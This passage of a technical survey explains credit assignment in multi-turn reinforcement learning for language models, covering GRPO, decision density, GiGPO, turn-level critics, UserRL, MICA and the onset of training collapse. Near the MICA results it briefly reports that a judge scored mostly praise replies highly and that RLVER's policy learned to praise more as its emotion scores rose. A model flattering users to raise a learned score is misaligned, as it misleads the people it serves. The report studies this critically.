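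However, all nine test users were language models and may share habits that people lack. The human study by Suh and colleagues covers only writing tasks scored by judge models, and on WildBench their choice of simulator made no significant difference to mathematics or coding. There is much less evidence from people for conversations whose results are checked by a program, although UserRL includes a small test.

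## Why is it hard to tell which turn earned the reward?

Even with a realistic simulated user and a reliable check of the result, the policy usually gets one score for the whole conversation. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which turns caused that score.

Suppose the Lisbon conversation lasts twenty turns and ends with a plan that fits the traveller's budget and dates. It succeeds because the model asks about the budget in turn 2 and the dates in turn 5. The other eighteen turns could have gone differently without changing the result. In turn 9, for instance, the model asks again for the budget the traveller has already given.

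### One advantage for twenty turns

GRPO gives every turn of a conversation the same advantage, just as it does every line of a mathematics solution. If two of eight rollouts succeed, all twenty turns of this one get +1.73, including the needless question in turn 9. In another rollout, the model might ask the same two good questions but add up the prices wrongly at the end, so the conversation fails and both questions get −0.58. Long turns also have more weight, because a 300-token list of hotels contributes twenty times as many terms to the update as a 15-token question.

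Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *ProAS*, measured how often GRPO rewards useless steps in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They compared each action with a graph of valid steps taken from successful attempts. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 41.6% of the actions in successful ALFWorld attempts fell outside the graph, as did 39.6% in WebShop. GRPO still reinforced these actions, though some may have been valid steps that the graph didn't yet contain. Useless steps can also harm later performance. In one ALFWorld task, adding four useless steps to the history cut the success rate over 50 continuations from 82% to 58%, even though the household was in the same state.

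Blaming every action in a failed attempt equally is just as crude. Ding and colleagues took one failed attempt, blocked a single action and let the model continue from there. Blocking an early action led to success in 24% of continuations and blocking one near the end never did, yet GRPO would have penalized both actions equally.

As with single answers, these errors partly cancel out over many rollouts. If the needless question lowers the chance of success, GRPO will discourage it on average, and if it makes no difference, the updates that encourage and discourage it will balance out. The main problem with uniform credit is therefore noise, which takes more conversations to average out.

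### Why routine turns add noise

Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, relate this cost to the share of turns that affect the result. They call a state routine if every reply the policy might give there leads to the same distribution of final rewards. Otherwise the state is critical, or decisive. If a conversation has $T$ turns and $C$ of them are decisive on average, its decision density is

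$$\rho = \frac{C}{T}$$

The Lisbon conversation has a density of 2/20 = 0.1.

Write $u_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the direction that makes the reply in turn $t$ more likely. GRPO multiplies it by the advantage $\hat A$ of the whole conversation. In a routine turn, the reply has no influence on the reward, so the average advantage is the same number $c$ whichever reply the policy gives. The average contribution of that turn to the update is then

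$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A\,u_t \mid s_t] = c\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = c\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = 0$$

The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum cannot change.

A single conversation still changes the policy at turns that had no effect on the reward. Suppose the policy opens a routine reply with "Sure" or "Of course", each half the time, and one parameter controls the choice. Then $u_t$ is +0.5 for "Sure" and −0.5 for "Of course". In a successful conversation with an advantage of +1.73, the parameter moves up by about 0.87 if the policy chose "Sure" and down by the same amount if it chose "Of course", even though the choice made no difference. These movements average to zero, but each one adds noise to the update.

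A perfect critic avoids this noise. It predicts the same chance of success before and after the routine reply, so that turn's advantage is zero in every conversation.

### The square-root law

Pernot and Retault measure the quality of an update by its signal-to-noise ratio, the size of the average update divided by its standard deviation. Their argument keeps the number of decisive turns fixed and adds routine ones:

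1. The average update comes only from the decisive turns, so its size stays about the same with either kind of credit.
2. With a perfect critic, routine turns contribute nothing, so the variance also stays about the same.
3. With one advantage for the whole conversation, each routine turn adds some variance, so the total grows in proportion to $T$.

With $C$ fixed, the ratio between the two methods therefore grows as

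$$\frac{\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{turn}}}{\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{conversation}}} \propto \sqrt{T} \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho}}$$

At a density of 0.1, scoring single turns helps $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times as much as it would in a conversation with no routine turns. Averaging over $n$ independent conversations improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of $\sqrt n$, so GRPO would need roughly ten times as many conversations to make up that factor.

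The third step assumes that the policy still varies its routine replies. If it writes "Sure" 99% of the time, the variance of $u_t$ falls from 0.25 to about 0.01, and the turn adds little noise. Policies often become more predictable late in training, so the law gives an upper limit on how fast the gap grows.

### A test with doors

Pernot and Retault tested the law in a small artificial game. The policy, a network with about 30,000 parameters, makes four decisive choices, each time picking from four doors, only one of which is correct. Between these, it makes up to 50 routine choices for each decisive one, and every path leads to an equivalent part of the game. The policy receives a reward only at the end, equal to the fraction of decisive choices it got right.

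| Decision density | Signal-to-noise ratio, single-turn credit relative to uniform credit | Training steps to target, uniform credit | Training steps to target, single-turn credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 76–78 | 76–78 |
| 1/51 | 17.4 | 225 | 102 |

Across all the densities tested, the ratio rose as density fell, with a fitted exponent of −0.508, close to the predicted −0.5. But at the lowest density, the 17-fold advantage made training only about twice as fast. The ratio was measured with an untrained policy and an exact critic, whereas the training runs estimated each turn's value from eight extra rollouts. A cleaner update also doesn't translate directly into faster learning.

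Counting steps understates how much compute single-turn credit used. At the lowest density, an attempt has 204 turns, so running eight extra rollouts from each turn adds 1,632 partial rollouts per attempt.

Pernot and Retault conclude that density matters more than length, and that GRPO can remain competitive in long tasks where most turns are decisive. Their experiments don't really test this, because every game had four decisive choices, so lowering the density also made the game longer. The ratio of 2.3 at density 1 suggests that length may matter by itself. Even without routine turns, uniform credit means that the credit for each door also depends on luck at the other three, and a game with twenty decisive doors would probably make this worse.

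They also tested no language-model agents, where a critic has to learn its predictions and will get some of them wrong. If $\sigma^2$ is the noise per turn that these errors add to the update, the benefit becomes proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho+\sigma^2}}$$

Ignoring constants, at a density of 0.1 the formula gives 3.2 with a perfect critic, 2.2 if $\sigma^2$ is 0.1, and 1 if $\sigma^2$ is 0.9, so a sufficiently inaccurate critic cancels the gain from low density. The formula also assumes that the critic's errors average out. A critic that consistently overrates confident replies, for example, would push the policy in the wrong direction no matter how many conversations the policy trained on.

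### Comparing actions from the same state

One way to do without a critic is to compare different actions taken from the same state. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced GiGPO, which makes this comparison at states that happen to recur within a group of rollouts.

Suppose two WebShop rollouts reach the same page of search results. In one, the model opens the second item, goes back, opens the first item and buys it, which earns a reward of 1. In the other, it moves to the next page and never finds the right product. GiGPO now has three actions from one state. It discounts the final reward for each step of delay, so with a discount of 0.95 the actions get these scores:

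| Action on the results page | Discounted reward | Difference from the mean of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Open the first item | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Open the second item | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Go to the next page | 0 | −0.60 |

The order is right, but the detour to the second item still gets a positive score because the model recovered from it. More visits to the page would give a fairer comparison. GiGPO adds this step-level advantage to the usual advantage for the whole rollout.

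With Qwen2.5-1.5B, it raised success from GRPO's 72.8% to 86.1% in ALFWorld and from 56.8% to 67.4% in WebShop. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 12.6 and 9.1 points. The extra calculation took about half a second of a six-minute training iteration.

These environments suit the method because their states recur often. Feng and colleagues found that more than 65% of ALFWorld states recurred, partly because models repeat failed actions or walk in circles. Even there, *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that 30 to 36% of steps had no match and so got no step-level signal.

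### Why this fails in open conversation

In ALFWorld, two rollouts can take different routes and reach the same state, such as being in the same kitchen holding the same mug. A conversation's state includes its full wording, so if one rollout begins with "What's your budget?" and another with "How much would you like to spend?", they will never share an exact state again. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore rules out same-state grouping for emotional-support dialogue. Because no state recurs after the opening message, GiGPO has nothing to compare in later turns and gives them the same credit as GRPO.

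Fang and colleagues match steps more loosely, comparing each step with all the others and giving more weight to those with similar wording. In ALFWorld, this raised the small Qwen model's success rate from 85.2% with GiGPO to 90.6%. But similar wording is a poor guide in the Lisbon conversation, because a history with a budget of €800 and one with €1,800 differ by a few characters but call for different plans.

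Researchers can also create matching states by restarting the conversation from the same point with different replies. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, Zhang (2026) shows that this gives an unbiased estimate of how much one reply improves on another, provided that everything affecting the outcome starts out the same. A program can meet this condition with a simulated user by restoring both the text and the user's hidden instructions, but a real traveller can't forget one reply before responding to another.

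Restarting quickly becomes expensive. If the policy tries four replies in every turn and continues from each of them, the tree has 4 branches after one turn, 16 after two and

$$4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

after ten. After twenty turns it has about 1.1 trillion. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) calls full expansion infeasible for this reason. *ATPO* (2026), which deals with medical dialogue, expands the tree selectively and spends more samples where the outcome is uncertain.

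Trying four replies at each of the ten turns in one conversation, and finishing each attempt once, would take far fewer replies, only 220 in total. But each reply would be judged by a single success or failure. If the chance of success is about half, an estimate from eight continuations has a standard error of 18 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points takes 100 continuations for each reply. A useful question that raises the chance of success from 50% to 60% is therefore hard to detect, even when every attempt starts from the same state.

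### How many turns of a conversation matter?

No one has yet measured the decision density of the conversations used to train language models, but there is some indirect evidence.

Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2025), in *Hanging in the Balance*, studied text conversations between people in crisis and trained counsellors. At each point where a counsellor was about to answer, they had a language model write ten possible replies $u'$. A second model predicted how likely the person was to abandon the conversation after each one. They scored the moment by how much these predictions varied:

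$$\mathrm{PIV} = \mathrm{Var}_{u'}\left[P(\text{abandons} \mid \text{conversation so far},\, u')\right]$$

A request such as "What should I do now?" tended to score high, and "Thank you so much" tended to score low. Counsellors took 7.5 seconds longer to answer at the highest-scoring moments than at the lowest-scoring ones. Their answers changed the predicted outcome much more at the highest-scoring moments and hardly changed it at the lowest. This fits the idea that some turns are routine and others decisive, but the comparison used only the top and bottom tenth of moments, so it doesn't show what share of turns is decisive. The predictions were also only 73% accurate.

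Li and colleagues roughly estimated how much individual replies affect the score when a task arrives in pieces. They took 237 conversations in which models had done worse than with the full instruction, replaced one earlier reply at a time with "Acknowledged", and let the model rewrite everything after it. On average, 57.6% of these replacements left the score unchanged, 31.5% improved it and 10.8% lowered it. At least one replacement improved the score in 151 conversations, and in 100 of those, several different replacements did. A turn's distance from the end had almost no bearing on its effect.

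If the 42% of turns that changed the score were all decisive, the square-root law would give a factor of only about 1.5. But 42% is not the true density of decisive turns. The experiment may have overcounted them, because it used a fixed replacement that the policy would rarely write itself, and some scores would have changed by chance when the model rewrote its replies. It may also have missed some, because the user's messages stayed the same and a good question couldn't bring out new information. Nearly every message in these tasks adds a requirement, which leaves little room for small talk.

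Results differ on longer household tasks. *PivotOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used a program that computes the shortest way to finish each ALFWorld task. In 59% of failed attempts by three Qwen3 models, at least one action made the remaining route longer or the task impossible. The first such mistake typically came between turns 8 and 12 of 30. For the 8-billion-parameter model, correcting that action raised success on a replay from 8% to 59%.

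Leaving the mistake in place and correcting the next two actions worked almost as well, with 58% success. So the models could still have recovered in later turns, but they seldom did. This shows a weakness in using decision density to guide training, because its definition covers only replies that the policy might give. A turn can look routine because nothing is at stake, or because the policy almost never tries the reply that would help. If that reply appears in none of the rollouts, better credit assignment can't reinforce it.

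The density of decisive turns also depends on the reward. When a program checks only the final database in a customer-service task, most greetings and explanations probably have little effect on the score, so density should be low. An emotion score can change after every reply, so nearly every turn is decisive. Giving every turn equal credit is still a problem, as *EIBench* points out, because one conversation can contain some replies that calm the user and others that upset them, and the final score doesn't separate the two.

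## Which methods give credit to single turns, and what do they gain?

The most direct way to separate the replies that calmed a user from those that upset them is to score each reply. Such a score is a turn-level reward, $r_t$ for turn $t$. Training on it alone can make a policy short-sighted, because some useful turns pay off only later. Many methods therefore use the reward-to-go, which adds later rewards to the turn's own and discounts them for the delay:

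$$R_t = \sum_{j=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-t}\, r_j$$

Suppose the model in the Lisbon conversation asks about the budget, asks the same question again, searches for trips and then offers the best one. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the scores might be:

| Turn | What the model does | Own reward | Reward-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks about the budget | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| 2 | Asks again | 0 | 0.80 |
| 3 | Searches for trips | 0.2 | 1.00 |
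| 4 | Offers the best trip | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The budget question now gets credit for the plan it made possible. The needless repeat gets credit for the plan too, because reward-to-go counts all the reward that comes after a turn, whether or not the turn caused it. Telling these cases apart requires something to compare each turn with, and methods differ mainly in how they get that comparison.

### Scores for each turn

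*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment* (2025) describes a model that searches Wikipedia before it answers a question. When the model was trained with credit for single turns, it always called the search tool successfully and gave exactly the right answer 50% of the time. Models trained with one advantage for the whole attempt failed to use the tool and gave exactly the right answer 20 to 30% of the time. Much of the gain may therefore come from getting the model to search at all.

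Zhang's survey of credit assignment describes several ways to score turns. In one, a program checks turns with a definite result, such as a database query, and a judge model scores plans and messages. Another method, TARL, uses a judge model to evaluate turns. It raised the pass rate on τ-bench by more than 6% over other reinforcement learning methods, but it also added mathematics problems to the training. ITPO derives turn scores from changes in the policy's own word probabilities. In tutoring and recommendation, it did about as well as separately trained critics and needed much less computation.

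A score based only on the transcript is fundamentally limited because the transcript doesn't show what would have happened after a different reply. Zhang constructs two cases with identical text, actions and rewards but different hidden circumstances. The action raises the expected reward by 0.5 in one case and lowers it by 0.5 in the other, but no judge could distinguish the cases using the record alone.

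### A critic for whole turns

PPO's critic normally makes a prediction at every token. Li, Zhou and colleagues, in *Turn-PPO* (2026), apply it to whole turns instead. PPO's usual advantage estimate, a weighted sum of the critic's surprises $\delta$, then becomes

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

where $t$ counts turns and $\lambda$, at most 1, reduces the weight of later surprises. If the critic puts the chance of a good plan at 0.4 before the budget question and 0.6 after the traveller answers, the question's surprise is +0.2 with $\gamma = 1$. Asking again leaves the prediction at 0.6 and earns nothing, whereas reward-to-go gave the repeat 0.80.

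The choice of unit also affects how far back credit reaches. Suppose $\gamma\lambda = 0.95$ and a reply has 300 tokens. If $t$ counts tokens, a surprise one reply later has a weight of $0.95^{300}$, or about 0.0000002. If $t$ counts turns, a surprise ten turns later has a weight of 0.60. Setting $\gamma\lambda$ to 1 would keep the weight from shrinking, but it would also add more noise from everything that follows.

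Li, Zhou and colleagues found ordinary PPO more robust than GRPO on multi-turn tasks. According to Zhang, a per-turn version of PPO was more stable than ordinary PPO and reached better final results on WebShop and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Neither task has a user who replies. A critic for conversation would also have to predict how people respond, which is probably harder than predicting how a box will move.

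### A critic with hidden information

During training, developers often know things the policy doesn't, such as the traveller's budget or the reference answer. SWEET-RL (2025), a method from Meta, gives this information to the critic but not to the policy. As Zhang describes it, training works in three steps:

1. The policy takes part in conversations, seeing only what it would see in real use.
2. The critic scores each turn with access to the hidden information, which can include the reference answer and the rest of the conversation.
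3. The policy learns from these scores in the style of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies.

The critic in effect estimates an advantage $A(s_t, m_t, g)$ for the reply $m_t$, where $g$ is what the user wants. It can give a high score to a good question even when nothing in the conversation so far proves it was good. In CriticSearch, a related method for search tasks, a fixed model is given the correct answers and scores each search afterwards. Zhang reports that training became faster and more stable.

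A critic with access to hidden information can also overrate a lucky guess. Suppose half of all travellers have €800 and half have €1,800. Asking about budget first leads to a good plan 80% of the time in both groups. Proposing a €1,400 trip without asking works for 10% of the first group and 90% of the second, or 50% overall. A critic given the budget will still score the guess higher than the question for every traveller with €1,800.

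These errors average out if training uses the size of each difference, because guessing scores 0.1 higher than asking with half of the travellers and 0.7 lower with the others. If training records only which reply was better, guessing wins half the comparisons and training does not favour asking. Preference pairs built from such a critic therefore need to account for the information available to the policy when it replied.

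### Simulating the rest of the conversation

A reply's value can also come from playing out what happens next. CollabLLM (2025), by Shirley Wu, Michel Galley and others, rewards a reply for how well it enables later collaboration with the user, according to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running the method in an open-source training library. The general procedure is to let a simulated user and the model continue from the reply several times, score each continuation and take the average:

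$$\hat Q(s_t, m_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} S(c_k)$$

Here $c_k$ is the $k$th continued conversation and $S$ is its score. If three continuations after the budget question score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and three after the July plan score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, the question has a value of 0.8 and the plan has a value of 0.3, even though the question contains no plan.

This method needs no critic, but it must generate $K$ extra stretches of conversation for every reply. Because simulated users tend to be more forthcoming than people, it could also overrate questions that real users would ignore or answer vaguely. AgentPRM, another method in Zhang's survey, avoids these continuations by training a critic on tool use, programming and web tasks. It reports eight times better sample efficiency than learning from the continuations.

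### Changing the weight of a shared score

Some methods keep the single reward at the end and change how much of it reaches each turn. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) shows how uniform credit can discourage useful actions in tasks with software tools. In a version of GRPO that normalizes rewards over turns, the total credit for tool calls has the same sign as

$$\bar m^{+} - \bar m^{-}$$

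where $\bar m^{+}$ is the average number of tool-call tokens per turn in correct attempts and $\bar m^{-}$ is the average in wrong ones. Suppose five of eight attempts succeed, each with two turns and 40 tool-call tokens, and three fail, each with four turns and 120. The averages are 20 and 30, so the total is negative even though most attempts succeeded. This can easily happen, because models tend to try again after a failed call. Clarifying questions could suffer in the same way if a policy asks more of them in conversations that are going badly.

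The proposed remedy raises the advantage of all tool-call tokens until their average is no longer negative. It also compares attempts with and without tools and retrains the policy on calls from earlier successes. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the combination raised average accuracy on six reasoning tests by 4.6 points over GRPO and raised success in WebShop from 56.8% to 67.2%.

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) bases each turn's credit on the policy's own citations. During a long search, the policy summarizes its history and cites the turns that supplied important evidence. Because the policy could exploit this by citing every turn, the method checks the citations against other rollouts of the same question. Each turn gets the advantage $w_t\hat A$. The weight $w_t$ is largest in a successful rollout when the policy cites a matching turn in at least two successful rollouts and no failed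 ones. It falls back to 1 when the policy cites a matching turn in both successful and failed rollouts. Turns cited repeatedly, but only in failed rollouts, get a stronger penalty.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult search questions, this method beat the strongest earlier one by 8.5 points with Qwen3-8B and 5.6 with Qwen3-32B. With 83 test questions, these gains amount to about seven and five questions. The method can compare turns because it counts two searches that return much the same documents as the same turn. An open conversation has no equally simple test for whether two replies match.

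### UserRL's eight games

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, compared ways of scoring turns and trajectories in conversations with a simulated user. They built eight games, which they call gyms:

| Game | What the model has to do | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|
| TravelGym | Learn a traveller's preferences and choose bookings | 0.2 for a useful question or search, 0.8 for an acceptable option, 1 for the best |
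| TurtleGym | Uncover the hidden twist in a story | An explanation that improves on its best so far |
| FunctionGym | Work out a hidden rule for four numbers | 1 for the right result on a test case |
| TauGym | Complete τ-bench's shop and airline tasks | τ-bench's own scoring |
| PersuadeGym | Argue a user out of an opinion | One sixth for each step toward strong disagreement |
| IntentionGym | Find the details missing from a vague request | 0.4 to 1 for a detail, less 0.2 for each extra one in the same question |
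| TelepathyGym | Guess what the user is thinking of | 1 for a correct guess |
| SearchGym | Answer questions with the help of web search | 1 for a correct answer |

The models were trained on the first five games, and the other three were used only for testing. The rewards are only partly verifiable, because a program can check FunctionGym's number exactly, but a language model judges whether a story explanation is right or whether an argument has changed the user's mind.

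Qian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 1,000 conversations that GPT-4o produced, then trained them with GRPO. Each task had eight rollouts of up to 16 turns. Qwen3-32B played the user in training, and GPT-4o did in tests. Models that skipped the initial fine-tuning stopped improving early and at a lower level.

For single turns, they tried four schemes:

- The naive scheme uses the raw reward $r_t$.
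- The equalized scheme gives every turn the same constant.
- Reward-to-go uses $R_t$.
- Exponential mapping moves rewards from the range 0–1 into the range 0.5–1, so that small progress still counts:

$$\tilde r_t = 0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{1-e^{-k r_t}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

With their setting of $k = 2$, a reward of 0 becomes 0.5, a reward of 0.2 becomes 0.69, and a reward of 1 stays at 1.

The score for a whole trajectory was either the sum of its turn rewards or the discounted reward-to-go from the first turn, with $\gamma = 0.8$. The Lisbon conversation has a sum of 1.4 with or without the repeated question. Its reward-to-go is 0.84 with the repeat and 1.00 without it, so only the reward-to-go is higher for the shorter conversation.

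Discounting can also provide a training signal in groups that would otherwise give none. If all eight rollouts of a guessing game end with the right answer, their undiscounted rewards each sum to 1, so GRPO has no differences to train on. If the rollouts reach the answer at different turns, discounting scores the earlier ones higher, and the policy can learn to answer in fewer turns.

### What mattered in UserRL

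The average scores across the eight games were:

| Turn scoring | Trajectory scoring | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized | Reward-to-go | 0.527 | 0.565 |
| Reward-to-go | Reward-to-go | 0.490 | 0.554 |
| Exponential mapping | Reward-to-go | 0.515 | 0.534 |
| Equalized | Sum | 0.466 | 0.508 |

All four trained versions of the smaller model scored far above the untrained model's 0.293, and the best 8-billion-parameter version beat Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.470. Changing the trajectory score from a sum to reward-to-go helped models of both sizes, but the finer turn scores added nothing. Qian and colleagues conclude that how trajectories are scored matters more than distinguishing between turns.

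The averages depend heavily on one game, TravelGym, which supplied 471 of the 1,010 test cases and about 55% of the larger model's gain from 0.508 to 0.565. On TauGym, the plain sum did better, with 35 of 165 tasks solved against 30. Qian and colleagues don't report how much results varied between training runs, so the smaller differences between turn schemes could be chance.

The naive scheme is missing from the table because training with it quickly collapsed. Qian and colleagues blame the many turns that earn nothing. In TelepathyGym, for example, a good yes-or-no question gets a reward of 0 although it may rule out half of the possible answers. That explanation is plausible, but their formula for the advantage suggests another:

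$$\hat A_t = \frac{\tilde r_t - \mu}{\sigma + \eta}$$

Here $\tilde r_t$ is the score of one turn, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of whole trajectories, and $\eta$ is a small constant. The formula therefore compares the score of one turn with the average score of a whole trajectory. Suppose $\mu$ is 1.0. Under the naive scheme, the four turns of the Lisbon conversation then get −0.8, −1.0, −0.8 and 0 before the division. Training would discourage the first three turns and ignore the fourth, even though the conversation succeeded.

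Taken literally, the formula can't describe the equalized runs either. If every turn gets the same constant, every rollout in a group gets the same advantage, and the policy can't learn which rollouts succeeded. Since these runs produced the best results, the training must have used a different calculation, most likely GRPO's ordinary whole-trajectory advantage copied to each turn. Qian and colleagues do say that this scheme mirrors GRPO. But uncertainty about the calculation weakens the comparison between turn schemes, because a sensible turn score can fail if training compares it with the wrong average.

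### A small test with people

Five doctoral students in computer science then played the user in TurtleGym and TelepathyGym. In TelepathyGym, the smaller model's success rate rose from 61% with GPT-4o as the user to 78% with the students, and the larger model's from 56% to 78%. In TurtleGym, the smaller model's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

The students were told not to reveal answers, but they treated the games as a joint effort and often said more than yes or no. One, for example, hinted that an event was in the fairly recent past. The models used this help well, which is encouraging. However, computer scientists who are willing to play a guessing game are easier to work with than customers who have a problem. The test also used only the best model of each size, so it gives no evidence about which scoring scheme works best with people.

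### MICA: progress toward a supported state

MICA, the method for emotional-support dialogue by Zhang and colleagues, scores each reply by how much it reduces what the person still needs. A judge model tracks three needs: understanding of the situation, comfort, and encouragement to act. Treating them as coordinates $x$, $y$ and $z$, the distance from a fully supported state is

$$\phi_t = \sqrt{x_t^2 + y_t^2 + z_t^2}$$

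and the reward is the fall in that distance:

$$r_t = \phi_{t-1} - \phi_t$$

If a reply reduces the needs from 4, 4 and 7 to 2, 3 and 6, the distance falls from 9 to 7 and the reply gets a reward of 2. The distance itself also depends on everything that came before the reply, so if it were used as the reward, a poor reply to a nearly contented person could score better than an excellent reply to a distressed one. In one comparison using Qwen3-8B, the untrained model scored 13.3 on EMPA, a test of emotional support. Training on the distance raised the score to 18.2, while training on the fall in distance raised it to 38.5.

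With no discount, the rewards over a whole conversation add up to $\phi_0 - \phi_T$, because the intermediate distances cancel. All rollouts in a group begin at the same distance, so a method that uses only the sum ranks them by the person's final distance. Zhang and colleagues gave GRPO this sum, so GRPO and MICA both had the same judge's scores, but only MICA used them turn by turn.

MICA computes two advantages for turn $t$ of rollout $i$ and averages them:

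$$A^{\text{turn}}_{i,t} = \frac{R_{i,t} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}, \qquad A^{\text{group}}_{i,t} = \frac{r_{i,t} - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \hat A_{i,t} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{\text{turn}}_{i,t} + \tfrac{1}{2}A^{\text{group}}_{i,t}$$

The turn-level part compares a rollout's reward-to-go with that of the other rollouts at the same turn, using the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ for that turn. Each turn has its own average because reward-to-go changes systematically as a conversation goes on. Immediate rewards show no such trend, so the group-level part compares each one with the immediate rewards from all turns of all rollouts in the group.

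Suppose four rollouts have a reward-to-go of 2, 4, 4 and 6 at turn 3. The rollout with 6 gets a turn-level advantage of +1.41. If its reply was a painful question that briefly made the person feel worse, its group-level advantage might be −1. The average of the two advantages is +0.21, so training still mildly encourages the question.

Rollouts compared at the same turn can be in different situations. By turn 8, the person in one rollout may be nearly calm while the person in another is still upset, and the calmer one has less left to gain. rLLM's *RL Algorithms for Agents*, the documentation of a training library, notes that grouping steps by position works best when trajectories are symmetric, which conversations seldom are. The mismatch mostly adds noise, since it doesn't favour any particular reply on average. Also, if only one of MICA's four rollouts reaches turn 20, there is no other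 reward-to-go to compare with its own, so only the group-level part gives a signal.

### MICA's results

For Qwen3-32B, the scores were:

| Training | EMPA score | EMPA cases passed, out of 30 | EmoBench | EQ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9 | 19.0 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| GRPO, summed rewards | 73.6 | 21.0 | 57.0 | 74.6 |
| REINFORCE++, summed rewards | 74.2 | 21.7 | 57.2 | 74.7 |
| REINFORCE++, separate turn rewards | 78.3 | 23.3 | 57.0 | 75.2 |
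| MICA | 84.2 | 26.3 | 58.2 | 75.7 |

REINFORCE++ is another algorithm without a critic. Its two rows differ mainly in whether training adds up the turn rewards or keeps them separate. Keeping them separate raised the score by 4.1 points, and MICA's mixture added another 5.9. The gains were larger for Qwen2.5-7B, which went from 15.7 to 58.2 with MICA but only to 28.2 with GRPO.

Both parts of the mixture contributed. With Qwen2.5-7B, the group-level part alone scored 50.8 and the turn-level part alone scored 54.5. Giving more weight to the turn-level part lengthened conversations from about 27 turns to 32 and made results more consistent across trials.

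The large gains are all on EMPA, and Zhang and colleagues built their training environment from EMPA's method of generating scenarios, its simulated user and its three needs. The policy was therefore trained to satisfy the same criteria it was tested on. It hadn't simply memorized the test, because the test cases were different and Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced Qwen3-235B as both user and judge. On EmoBench and EQ-Bench, which measure emotional skills in other ways, Qwen3-32B gained only 1.7 points on each.

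Changing the judge model used in training moved the EMPA scores by at most 2.7 points, which suggests that the policy wasn't exploiting one judge's quirks. This stability doesn't show that the criteria measure what helps people. In a cheerful sample conversation with someone who has finally learned to parallel park, the judge gave 11 of 12 replies identical scores, and nearly all the replies were praise. The judge may separate good replies from poor ones better in harder conversations. RLVER's policy also learned to praise more as its emotion scores rose.

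### Why the two experiments disagree

In their work on UserRL, Qian and colleagues found that the score for the whole trajectory was decisive, while Zhang and colleagues found in their MICA experiments that the gain came from scoring single turns. The results conflict less than they seem to, because neither team tested the change that helped the other. Qian and colleagues didn't compare a turn's reward-to-go with other rollouts at the same turn, and Zhang and colleagues didn't give GRPO a discounted trajectory score.

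The tasks also favour different changes. UserRL's games have a goal to reach within 16 turns, so rewarding early success is useful in training. Emotional support has no similar need for speed, and MICA's steadier policies took longer.

The quality of the turn scores probably matters most. UserRL gives many useful turns a score of 0, and exponential mapping then gives these and the bad turns the same 0.5. MICA's judge scores every reply for its effect on the person, so its scores are much more informative about each turn. If decision density alone mattered, we would expect the opposite pattern, because emotional support has few routine turns.

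MICA also used four rollouts per group, while UserRL used eight. Four final scores are a weak basis for comparison, but four 30-turn conversations supply 120 turn rewards. Finally, EMPA measures the same kind of progress that MICA rewards at every turn, whereas most of UserRL's tests depend on a right answer at the end.

A fair test would train the same model in the same environment with both trajectory scores and both ways of comparing turns, repeating each run several times. The Lisbon task would suit this test because a program can check after every turn whether the traveller has revealed the budget and the dates, and can check the finished plan against them. The turn scores would then be as reliable as the final score, and any remaining difference in results would come from how training uses them.

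## Why does multi-turn training collapse, and what prevents it?

Comparing methods of credit assignment requires stable training runs, and many multi-turn runs collapse. A policy can improve for a hundred steps and then lose most of what it gained. Sometimes its attempts become too similar to learn from. In other runs, the collapse starts with rounding errors in the training software or with broken turns that cause enormous updates.

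### What collapse looks like

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recorded how collapse develops in three small games and in WebShop, a shopping task. In Bandit, the model chooses once between two options with uncertain payoffs. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. In Frozen Lake, it crosses slippery ice, so a move may go the wrong way. The games used a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, and WebShop used one with 3 billion. Each training step used 16 rollouts from each of eight starting points, with at most five turns per rollout. None of these tasks is a conversation with a person, and Bandit has only one turn.

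With both PPO and GRPO, performance on WebShop kept improving, probably because the model was already fairly good at it, while performance on Bandit and Sokoban improved at first and then collapsed. Early in the Bandit runs, the model reasoned in varied ways about what reward each option might give, but later it repeated stock phrases. RAGEN calls this the echo trap. Training reinforces a line of reasoning that happened to get a reward, the policy repeats it, and the next batch of training data contains little else.

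The logs for PPO show the order of events:

| Game | Variety of rewards | Average reward | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Lowest around step 70 | Peaks at step 120 | Spikes at step 170 |
| Frozen Lake | Falls sharply at step 40 | Collapses at step 90 | Spikes at step 90 |
| Sokoban | Collapses near step 10 | Collapses near step 10 | Spikes at step 110 |

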